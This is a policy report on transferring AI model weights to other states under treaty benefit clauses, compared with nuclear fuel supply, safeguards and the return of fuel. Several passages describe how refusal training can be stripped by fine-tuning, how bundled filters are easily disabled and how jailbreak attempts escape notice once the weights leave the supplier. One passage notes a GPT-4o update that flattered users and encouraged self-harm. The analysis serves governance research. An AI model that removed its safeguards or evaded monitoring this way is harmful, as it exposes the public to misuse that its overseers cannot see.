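# Transferring AI model weights to other states: why copies cannot be recalled and built-in safeguards can be removed

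## What a state receives when it receives a model

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would give states access to advanced models if they accept limits on their own AI development. A provision like this, which promises the parties a share of a technology's gains, is called a benefit clause. In some versions, the supplier state or a company under its jurisdiction gives the recipient state a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. From the 1950s onward, the United States and other suppliers similarly offered nuclear reactors and fuel to states that accepted restrictions and inspections, and the suppliers could often take the fuel back after use. Whether such a bargain can work for AI depends largely on what the recipient holds once the weights have arrived.

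### Weights, and what it takes to run them

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of small processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, none of them written by hand.

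Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no settled way of answering questions. They then refine it in post-training, which takes less computing power but a great deal of human labour. Much of this work is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. A hospital, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

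Refusal training happens late in a model's training. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines to give, for example, bomb-making instructions. Most of the knowledge it would need to answer stays in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

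To run a model, a holder needs the file of weights, software that performs the calculations, and chips with enough memory. At one byte per weight, a model of 500 billion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it while it runs, though serving a whole civil service would take many more, because each chip can handle only so many users at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that the largest models still demand substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. States are usually in that group. A state that receives the weights also avoids the largest expense, since Bengio and colleagues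 estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most people who use advanced AI never hold the model's weights. They use an application or connect their own software to the supplier's servers, exchanging requests and answers while the weights stay on those servers. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1, have weights that the developer publishes for anyone to download.

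A weight transfer to one state lies between these arrangements. The supplier chooses who receives the file and agrees a licence with them, but the recipient can do everything on its own computers that a member of the public can do with a downloaded model. Research on open-weight models is therefore the best available evidence of what a recipient state *could* do with licensed weights. It is weaker evidence of what a state *would* do, because governments, unlike anonymous downloaders, have treaty obligations and a reputation to lose.

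### One request in two settings

AI developers use the word "safeguards" for measures that keep a model from causing harm. Built-in safeguards, mainly refusal training, are part of the weights themselves; Bengio and colleagues describe them as "baked into the model parameters". External safeguards, such as input filters, usage monitoring and account bans, run outside the model on the operator's computers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how separate the two kinds are. Anthropic, an American developer, offers Fable 5.1 to the general public and Mythos 5.1, with some restrictions relaxed, to vetted organisations. The two are configurations of one model, "sharing identical model weights", so everything that distinguishes them is outside the weights file.

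Suppose someone asks a model to find a weakness in the software that controls a city's water pumps and write a program that shuts the pumps down.

Several safeguards apply when this request goes to the supplier's servers. One example is Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, whose protections Anthropic described in some detail at its launch in June 2026. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse, examine the request. If they flag it as related to cybersecurity, they block Fable 5 from responding, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8) handles the request instead, and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. These measures work whether or not Fable 5 itself would have refused the request.

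Anthropic's safeguards are imperfect. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic acknowledges that complete prevention is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This strategy assumes Anthropic can see the attempts.

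When someone sends a harmful request to a copy of a model on a government server in the recipient state, the supplier has no log of it, and no filter checks it unless the recipient has installed one. Without a filter, the model's refusal training is the only safeguard. That may well be enough in the model as delivered, but the person asking can reword the request a thousand times without the supplier noticing, and whoever holds the file can alter the weights until the refusals stop. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports a test by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. The model scored 97 out of 100 on a refusal benchmark as Meta had shipped it, and about 3 after someone had removed its refusal training.

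A weight transfer does not include the supplier's classifiers, its logs, its vetting of customers or its power to bar them. It also does not include the safety instructions a supplier may add to each conversation. Anthropic found that the instructions it uses on its own website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, but they are text on Anthropic's servers and are not part of the weights. The supplier also cannot correct its mistakes in a copy it does not run. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model and could not have withdrawn in the same way.

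The supplier could include filters with the weights. Casper and colleagues consider such tools valuable but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. OpenAI warned that some users of its gpt-oss models would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections on its servers. It published a "model card" for these models instead of its usual "system card" because other people would be building the systems. Microsoft and NVIDIA reach a similar conclusion about companies that run open-weight models. In a joint paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), they write that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". A responsible recipient state would probably build external safeguards, but it would maintain them itself and could switch them off. The supplier would depend on the recipient's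 reports, or on inspection rights, to learn whether they were running.

A state may also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. One of the main reasons to want the weights is to adapt the model to local needs, such as a language the developer neglected. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally eroded a model's safety training.

A supplier that transfers a model's weights also loses the ability to shut the model off. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and ordered Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it received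 a normal reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and an error message at 6:59. Access returned on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls. A copy of the weights on a foreign government's server would have kept running. The episode helps explain why a recipient state might insist on having the weights. A ministry that had built its services on Fable 5 would have lost those services that evening through a decision it had no part in.

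### The nuclear terms

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment, now done mostly in centrifuges, raises that share. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and U.S. law uses this threshold (*22 U.S.C. § 6324*). Weapons designers prefer around 90 percent. Suppliers first sent HEU abroad because many research reactors also ran on it.

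Spent reactor fuel is intensely radioactive and contains plutonium, which a state with a reprocessing plant can separate out and use in a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (HEU) containing 25 kilograms of U-235, as the approximate amounts at which a bomb becomes possible.

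The IAEA does this checking through what it calls safeguards. States declare their nuclear material and keep accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. Inspectors visit power plants, enrichment facilities, research reactors and waste sites, among other places (IAEA Bulletin, 2022). The IAEA then draws a conclusion about each state, and the scope of that conclusion varies. According to Hiroshima for Peace, in one year in the early 2020s the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries had remained in peaceful activities. Another 45 countries had not brought into force the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' access, and for them the IAEA could draw this conclusion only about the material they had declared.

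"Safeguards" therefore means different things in the two fields, and the meanings are easy to confuse in discussions of agreements that borrow from both. A safeguard on an AI model is a barrier meant to stop a harmful answer. IAEA safeguards, which have their own published glossary (IAEA, 2022), are a system of accounting and inspection that makes it likely that others will find out if a state diverts its uranium, but they do not block the diversion. The nearest equivalent in AI is usage monitoring, an external safeguard that the supplier loses when the weights leave its servers. Using the full term "IAEA safeguards" for the nuclear sense keeps the two apart.

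The low enrichment of reactor fuel is something like a built-in safeguard. A state that receives fuel enriched to 4 percent cannot make a weapon out of the uranium without enriching it further, which requires an industrial plant that is expensive and hard to hide. Refusal training has a comparable role in a transferred model, but the Llama result above suggests that it is not very hard to undo in a small model.

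### Two claims about weight transfers

The value of a clause that licenses weights to a recipient state depends on whether two claims are true.

- A weight transfer cannot be undone.
- The recipient, or anyone who obtains the file from it, can remove the protections shipped with the weights.

The literature on open-weight models supports both the claim that copies cannot be recalled and the claim that safeguards can be removed, but it is uncertain how far that literature applies to transfers between states. Bengio and colleagues state flatly that nobody can recall weights after release, but they are writing about public downloads, where copies multiply within hours. A single copy in a guarded government data centre is different, at least at first. Researchers are also developing training methods meant to help safeguards withstand modification. OpenAI reported that deliberately harmful fine-tuning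 of its gpt-oss models did not bring them up to its threshold for high-risk capability.

The two claims matter most in combination. If the supplier could retrieve the weights, it could take the model away from a recipient that had removed its safeguards, much as a fuel supplier can ask for its fuel back. If the safeguards survived any modification, the recipient could keep its copy for ever and the copy would still refuse to help attack the water pumps. If both claims hold, the supplier would have to judge any transfer as though it were permanently handing over a model without safeguards.

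## What draft agreements and current programmes offer recipient states

Two full treaty drafts, one from 2023 and one from 2025, promise their members some share in the gains from AI. Neither licenses model weights to a state or sets out how a state would return weights it already holds. The closest thing to a weight licence comes from a 2024 academic paper, whose author compares the licensed model to reactor fuel. Governments have dealt with weights mainly through export controls.

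### Treaties that cap training

Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so treaty drafters use training computation as a rough proxy for capability. They count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty of fourteen articles that restricts AI systems according to a count of computing operations (FLOP). Under Article II, each member state would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, states would allow development and use but regulate them, for instance through information-security rules, risk assessments and outside audits.

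Miotti's draft treaty rules out licensing the weights of the strongest models, because no supplier could lawfully transfer them and no recipient could lawfully keep them. Its cap is low enough to cover two models that anyone can already download. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. A state that joined the treaty would have to stop everyone on its territory from possessing files that many people there already have, and the draft includes no procedure for finding or deleting them.

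Under Article IV, member states would write and rehearse emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run or stopping a dangerous model from spreading. To stop a model from spreading, Miotti gives the example of withdrawing access to its application programming interface (API), the channel through which other people's software sends requests to the supplier's servers. This would work only if the weights had never left those servers.

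Under Article III, the members would review the cap at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to lower it, because better algorithms allow developers to build equally capable models with less computation. If a supplier licensed a model that took 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the members lowered the cap to 5 × 10²³ two years later, the recipient would be breaking the treaty by keeping a model it had received legally. Under Article XIII, a state could also withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice, with no duty to delete or return anything.

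The benefit clause, Article VII, is a single sentence committing member states to work together in good faith on measures to ensure that the potential benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally". Miotti does not specify whether the benefits are models, chips or money, who would supply them, or by when. Under Article VI, members would negotiate a new international agency to verify compliance, do research and adjust the caps, but sharing benefits is not one of its tasks. A state deciding whether to give up its own AI development could not tell from this text what it would get in return.

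### A treaty that lets states keep what they have

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes creating artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would threaten human survival. Their draft has fifteen articles and starts from a coalition led by the United States and China. Like Miotti's, it sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but on new training rather than possession.

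Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train as of mid-2025. They conclude that preventing people from using these models is not feasible, since developers have published the weights of many of them. However, they consider it feasible to stop anyone from substantially improving the models. Under their proposal, states would therefore ban further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP on any existing model.

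That limit would do little to protect a model's refusal training. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s, a common data-centre chip from NVIDIA, need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so they would take around ten weeks to reach 10²³. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data needs far less. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Fine-tuning a model of 500 billion weights on 10 million tokens would therefore take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. States would have to report only training runs above 10²² FLOP, more than 300 times as much. The limit could well achieve its aim of stopping models from becoming more capable, but a state could still retrain a model's refusals without reporting it.

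The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues promises narrower benefits than the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose preamble they quote as their precedent. The NPT preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. In the draft's preamble, the parties seek "to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, which is a weaker commitment because it only lets states keep using what they can already use. Article XIII of the draft explicitly gives member states no access to models they did not train, except where the owner grants it.

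Under this draft, only the coalition's technical body would have a right to receive weights. A state that conducts a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give it copies of the model on request, including the finished version. The technical body would use the copies for monitoring and would not pass them on to poorer members. Scher and colleagues describe measures to keep the copies secure.

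Members would receive hardware. Only they could own or run AI chips that might, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues call the ability to make and own chips a positive incentive to join, and add that members could also cut non-members off from rented chips and from models offered through an API.

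Chips suit a conditional bargain better than weights do, because inspectors can count them. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility under continuous monitoring, possibly with a device that lets the coalition's governing council switch the chips off remotely. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice. During that time, it would have to move its large chip clusters, and other assets that could help build superintelligence, out of its territory and into approved custody, or make them permanently unusable. This resembles a take-back clause, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

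The clause does not name weights, however, and its example of another asset is equipment for making advanced chips. The omission matters because running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a model of 500 billion weights needs only half that many. A departing state could surrender every declared cluster, keep the weights on a drive, and run the model on chips that the coalition never monitored. This setup could serve only a modest number of users, but that would be enough for a small team of attackers. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the state could face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Using an old model for ordinary crime or espionage would probably not trigger these measures.

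A companion version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would give smaller states more influence than the MIRI version, in which the United States and China are the only initial members of the governing council and either can veto decisions. In the companion version, every member has a vote in a general conference, and ten of the fifteen council seats rotate among elected states. It also adds a small provision for aid, a fund to which members could contribute voluntarily. The fund would support, among other things, "beneficial uses of safe AI" in other member states, and is loosely modelled on the IAEA's network of nuclear security support centres. Recipients could not count on this money, since donors would decide each year whether to give any.

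### Weights under licence

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes much closer to a weight licence. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes four institutions that governments might build over years or decades. One is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, which would pool money, chips and expertise to train very large models at a single, heavily guarded site. The partnership would then have to decide how to share each model.

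Belfield sets out two ways to give participating states access to a model. In the first, the partnership keeps the weights, and users in all participating states reach the model through a central API. This gives better information security and makes theft or misuse less likely. In the second, which requires a sufficiently secure system, the partnership transfers the weights to "licensed entities in each participating country", either companies or public agencies. A licensed entity could fine-tune the model and offer its own API to users at home. A health ministry, for example, might adapt the model to its national treatment guidelines and run it for every hospital in the country.

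Belfield gives two reasons why a state might prefer the second arrangement. States and companies may simply want to have the weights, and running a model in several places can be faster and more efficient than sending every request to one distant site. The first reason probably matters more politically, especially since the Fable 5 suspension.

Belfield compares licensing AI models to supplying nuclear fuel. A central plant enriches uranium to the low level that power stations need and ships it to them, and inspectors watch for anyone diverting the fuel or the plutonium that forms in it. Similarly, Belfield writes, someone would have to monitor the licensed entities to prevent them from copying the model, passing it on, or fine-tuning it in ways that give it dangerous capabilities. The International AI Agency that Belfield proposes, modelled on the IAEA, could oversee the transfers and the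 licensees.

Part of the paper counts against this comparison. Critics of an IAEA for AI have objected that AI is intangible software, while uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh. Belfield answers that this may be true of the trained model but is certainly not true of the training process, which needs enormous quantities of chips and electricity. That is a good answer if the aim is to control training, but it does not help with licensed weights, because a licence hands over the trained model, about which Belfield grants that the critics may be right. An inspector would learn much less about diversion from finding the licensed file in place than from finding all the declared fuel rods, since copying the file leaves the original unchanged. Monitoring would have to cover the computers, the network connections and the staff, and the value of such a licence depends mostly on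 whether it could do so reliably.

Preventing theft raises a similar difficulty. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and only the fourth and fifth to stop determined states. According to Belfield, no AI company had reached the third level in 2024. Reaching the upper levels would mean vetting employees' finances and family ties, restricting their travel and having them work in windowless rooms without their own phones. The partnership might manage this at one site in the United States, but under the second arrangement every licensed entity in every participating state would have to do the same, because thieves could target the least protected copy.

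The recipients Belfield has in mind are American allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, which would get weights in return for helping to pay for the project. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries receive aircraft and technology in tiers that partly reflect how much they contributed. For other states, the International AI Agency would promote access and benefit sharing, including training and computing infrastructure, and only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. So for states that earn their benefits by accepting limits, the main reward is hardware, as it is in the MIRI draft.

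### What kind of benefit a set of weights is

The literature on benefit sharing is broader than these treaty proposals and less concerned with enforcement. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, summarise a longer report from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They distinguish three kinds of sharing:

- Sharing development resources means providing computing power, technical training, datasets or information about how to train models.
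- Sharing access means making finished AI systems available more widely, for instance through lower prices in poorer countries or export financing.
- Sharing financial proceeds means redistributing money, for instance through a global fund or a bond that buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends.

Weights are not among their examples, and it isn't obvious where they belong. A ministry that only runs a licensed model has access to a finished system. If its engineers fine-tune the model and build new products from it, the same file becomes a development resource. Clare and colleagues consider access relatively easy to arrange but in need of careful governance against malicious use. Development resources, in their view, help countries build their own AI capabilities but may also spread powerful technology that has military uses. A weight transfer brings both sets of problems, and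 the supplier cannot choose to provide only access.

Clare and colleagues also separate three motives for sharing, which have different implications for whether to share weights. Some people want AI to speed up economic growth in poorer countries, and cheap API access may be enough for that. Others want states to become technologically independent, and holding the weights is a large part of that. A third group, mainly in the leading AI states, sees sharing as a foreign policy tool, for example to get other states to accept common safety rules in exchange for access.

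The second and third motives conflict. A supplier that makes access conditional needs to be able to end it. Clare and colleagues list dependence on foreign suppliers as a drawback for states that seek independence, but note that a leading state may see it as an advantage. Transferring weights removes much of this dependence, and therefore much of the supplier's leverage. A state that receives weights for joining an agreement gets its reward when the file arrives, while its own obligations run for years. The supplier might still withhold newer models, but it could do that without having transferred the old one.

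Another objection is that benefit sharing may be redundant. Clare and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the cost of using advanced models through an API is falling fast. A recipient state has no reason to accept limits in return for a licensed model unless that model is better than the best one it could download for free. But misuse of a model that good would also add to what attackers can already do.

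*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the University of Oxford, defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains under conditions of safety, with particular attention to Global Majority countries, roughly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

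Many forms of aid can satisfy both the second and third pillars fairly easily. Training doctors to use a diagnostic system, for example, does not spread a weapon. The two pillars are hard to reconcile when the aid is the weights of a leading general model. A model that helps a water utility find flaws in its own pump software could also help an attacker find them. After a transfer, only the recipient can try to tell these uses apart, so the transfer satisfies the third pillar only if the model is not very dangerous or the recipient is very reliable.

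### Export rules and open weights

The US government made the most direct attempt to control the transfer of weights, in a rule that never took full effect. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Alongside new limits on chip exports, the framework required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap in the two treaty drafts. Companies based in a group of close allies could receive such weights without an individual licence.

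The rule exempted published weights, since a licensing office can do little about a file that anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. It therefore controlled only models ahead of what was freely available, and that group would shrink whenever a developer published a stronger open-weight model. A benefit clause could lose its value in the same way. A licence that looked generous when a state signed the agreement might offer nothing better than what anyone could download two years later, while the limits the state had accepted in exchange would still apply.

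In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected models that stayed on Anthropic's own servers, which are much easier to control than transferred copies.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the organisation had 29 founding members in July 2026. A state that wants weights from China does not have to wait for a programme, because developers such as DeepSeek and Z.AI publish the weights of leading models. An American or allied supplier that offered a state licensed weights in return for inspections and limits on the state's own AI development would be competing with weights that the state can download without signing a treaty.

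## How supplied nuclear material is returned, and when it is not

Nuclear suppliers, unlike the drafters of these AI proposals, have had to work out how to take back what they supplied. Over several decades they have recovered thousands of kilograms of weapons-usable material, mostly in fuel from small research reactors. A return requires a legal claim to the material, a record of where it is, a container and route for shipping it, and a site that can receive it. The recipient state must also release the material, and some states have not done so.

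### The supplier's claim

Most buyers of reactor fuel own it, so the supplier's control over it depends on promises that the buyer's government made beforehand. In the United States these promises are made in a "123 agreement", named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country without one. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for members of Congress, lists the conditions that such an agreement must normally contain. The recipient promises not to use anything it receives for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose, to guard the material, and to ask for American consent before passing it on. The recipient also accepts IAEA safeguards for as long as it holds the material, even if the agreement ends.

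Another condition gives the United States the right to demand the material and equipment back if the recipient explodes a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates its IAEA safeguards agreement. This right also covers plutonium that forms in American fuel or in an American reactor, so a state that ran a US-supplied reactor on another country's uranium would have to hand over the plutonium if asked. Recognised nuclear-weapon states, such as China and Russia, do not have to accept this condition.

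The Act separately requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a state for a wider range of conduct, including a serious violation of an IAEA safeguards agreement, work on nuclear weapons, and help to another state that is seeking them. A state that violated its safeguards agreement without renouncing it would lose future deliveries, but the Act does not require its 123 agreement to give the United States a right to the return of fuel already delivered. The President can waive the export ban unless Congress objects within 60 days.

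The United States appears never to have invoked the right of return, and it has had few occasions to do so. Congress created the requirement in 1978, and when India next tested nuclear weapons, in 1998, American companies had exported no nuclear fuel to it for almost two decades.

Under a fuel lease, the supplier or a financial institution keeps ownership of the fuel and the reactor operator pays to use it. American electricity companies have long leased fuel domestically for financial reasons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Appendix V* describes a type of contract in which a trustee buys the fuel and leases it to the company for a rent that depends on how much heat the fuel produces. An international lease can also require the recipient to return the spent fuel. Because the recipient doesn't own the fuel, it has one less possible argument for keeping it. But the fuel is on the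 recipient's territory, so the owner needs the recipient's permission to send a ship or plane to collect it.

A supplier can also limit its losses if supplied material is not returned. One proposal, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management*, is for supplier states to grant long-term export licences to recipients that accept a second IAEA safeguards agreement, tied to the particular power plant. This agreement would stay inactive while the state's general one was in force. If the state left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the second agreement would take effect, and inspectors could keep checking any fuel that had not been removed.

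Between delivery and return, the supplier controls the material mainly through a veto. A recipient needs US approval before it enriches US-supplied uranium further or reprocesses spent fuel to extract the plutonium. Japan was the first country to test the current procedure, in August 1978, when it asked to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. The United States agreed, and in 1988 it gave Japan advance consent for 30 years of such shipments to Europe. It also approved the sea transport of the separated plutonium back to Japan. Japan therefore kept its access to the plutonium, in a form that is much easier to use in a weapon than spent fuel.

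### Counting the material

Nobody can tell whether all the material has come back without knowing how much there was. The accounts that IAEA inspectors check rest on one calculation, which a plant's operator makes for each period, usually about a year:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

An imaginary plant that makes fuel for research reactors starts the year with HEU containing 140 kilograms of U-235, receives another 60 kilograms and ships out 75. According to its records, 125 kilograms should remain. At the end of the year the staff stop work, clean out the machines, weigh and sample everything, and find 124 kilograms, so 1 kilogram is unaccounted for.

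That kilogram could be dust in a ventilation duct, uranium in the waste drums, an error in the measurements, or theft. Inspectors compare it with the measurement error they would expect. If each of the four figures is accurate to about 0.5 percent and the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of 0.7² + 0.3² + 0.375² + 0.62², or about 1.05 kilograms. Honest bookkeeping would often produce a gap of 1 kilogram, but a gap of 4 kilograms would be nearly four times the expected error, and the operator would have to explain it.

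The same method is less effective at larger plants. If the plant handled 25 times as much uranium with the same percentage errors, the expected error would be about 26 kilograms, slightly more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors at large plants cannot rely on the balance alone, so they also use cameras, seals and unannounced visits. Research reactors are much easier to check because their fuel comes in separate pieces that an inspector can count and identify. However, a running reactor consumes U-235 and produces plutonium, and the operator has to calculate both amounts from the reactor's output.

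When a country returns fuel, it records a shipment and the supplier records a receipt, and the two records should match. This check works only because the country no longer has the fuel it shipped, whereas a country that sends back a file can keep a copy.

Suppliers have not always kept good track of the material they exported. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined what the government knew about the nuclear material it had sent abroad. In 1992 Congress had ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, to report where all the exported highly enriched uranium was. The Commission estimated that 17,500 kilograms remained overseas and verified the location of 1,160 kilograms, less than 7 percent. US estimates matched partner countries' figures in 22 cases and differed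 in six, and in eight cases the partners did not answer in time.

The other 93 percent was not necessarily missing. The Commission had only 90 days, and it wrote that a full reconciliation might take several more months if EURATOM, the European nuclear authority, took part. GAO found no sign that anyone later completed it. GAO later recorded that the Energy Department completed a first inventory of US-origin HEU abroad only in 2013.

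The IAEA could not give the United States the missing information. Its inspectors verify that all of a country's declared uranium is present, but they do not track it by supplier, and the agency keeps each state's figures confidential unless the parties agree to share them. To find out how much US uranium was at a particular foreign site, American officials would have to ask the foreign government.

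As of 2011, the United States reconciled its accounts annually with five partners, only one of which provided figures for each facility. Japan's annual report ran to 69 pages, while EURATOM covered all 27 of its members on a single page. Australia reconciled its accounts every year with every country that held its uranium. US officials objected that facility-level detail would be a burden because the arrangements are reciprocal. Australia would have to report on a few sites, but the United States would have to report on hundreds that held Australian material. US agencies generally disagreed with GAO's recommendations and considered annual reconciliation with all partners unnecessary.

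The United States also had no right to check how well its partners guarded the material without their permission. US teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 and found that sites met international security guidelines about half the time. In a 2015 audit, GAO identified 11 important sites that American officials had not visited for over 20 years. Together, these sites held more than 3,500 kilograms of US-origin HEU.

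### A return from Caracas

The return of nuclear fuel from Venezuela in the spring of 2026 shows the practical steps. The RV-1 research reactor near Caracas dates from the 1960s, when the United States was promoting civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme. The reactor shut down in 1991. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (2026), most of its used fuel left the country in 1999. That left 20 British-supplied fuel assemblies, two American fuel plates and six small pieces of fuel known as coupons.

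The remaining fuel contained 13.5 kilograms of uranium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026), it was enriched to just above the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium (HEU). That is about 2.7 kilograms of U-235, roughly a tenth of what a bomb would need.

The US Energy Secretary raised the removal during a visit to Venezuela in February. In March a team from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, went to Caracas to find out what equipment the reactor had, whether the transport container would fit, and which permits and safety documents both countries would need. Their assessment determined the timetable. Meanwhile, staff in South Carolina retrained and got their own unloading equipment working again.

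Less than six weeks after the first visit, American and Venezuelan specialists had taken the fuel out of the reactor. They packed it in a cask, a heavy container that shields people from radiation and protects the fuel in an accident. The team measured radiation levels and checked that the paperwork met the receiving site's conditions. The cask then travelled 100 miles by road under escort to a port, where a specialised British ship collected it. It arrived in early May, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the operation (NNSA, 2026). The IAEA applied its safeguards throughout the journey, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*, so the fuel was always accounted for.

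After another radiation check at the port of Charleston, the cask went by road to Savannah River, which is storing it. The site will later dissolve the fuel in a chemical plant, separate the uranium and dilute it (known as down-blending) to below 20 percent for use in new types of reactor.

To down-blend 1 kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, at 90 percent U-235, into power-reactor fuel at 4.5 percent, a plant mixes it with about 22.5 kilograms of natural uranium at 0.7 percent. No one can use the resulting 23.5 kilograms in a bomb without an enrichment plant. The Venezuelan uranium needs only a little dilution to fall below the HEU threshold. Either way, down-blending eliminates the dangerous form of the material, so it is a more lasting remedy than moving the material to a better-guarded store.

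The last of the RV-1 fuel stayed in Caracas for 27 years after the 1999 shipment. Moving it took about three months once both governments wanted it gone.

### Programmes for research-reactor fuel

The United States began its present programme of taking back American research-reactor fuel in 1996, to keep HEU out of the hands of terrorists and of states seeking weapons. NNSA reports that since then it and its predecessors have removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries. By 2015 they had cleared all HEU from 28 countries and Taiwan, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 36*.

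Officials usually combine removal with conversion, in which they help the reactor's operator switch to fuel below 20 percent enrichment. The operator can continue doing research, so the government has less reason to resist. The Energy Department's plans for 2014 to 2019 covered 27 reactor conversions and the removal of 1,029 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, at a cost of $639 million.

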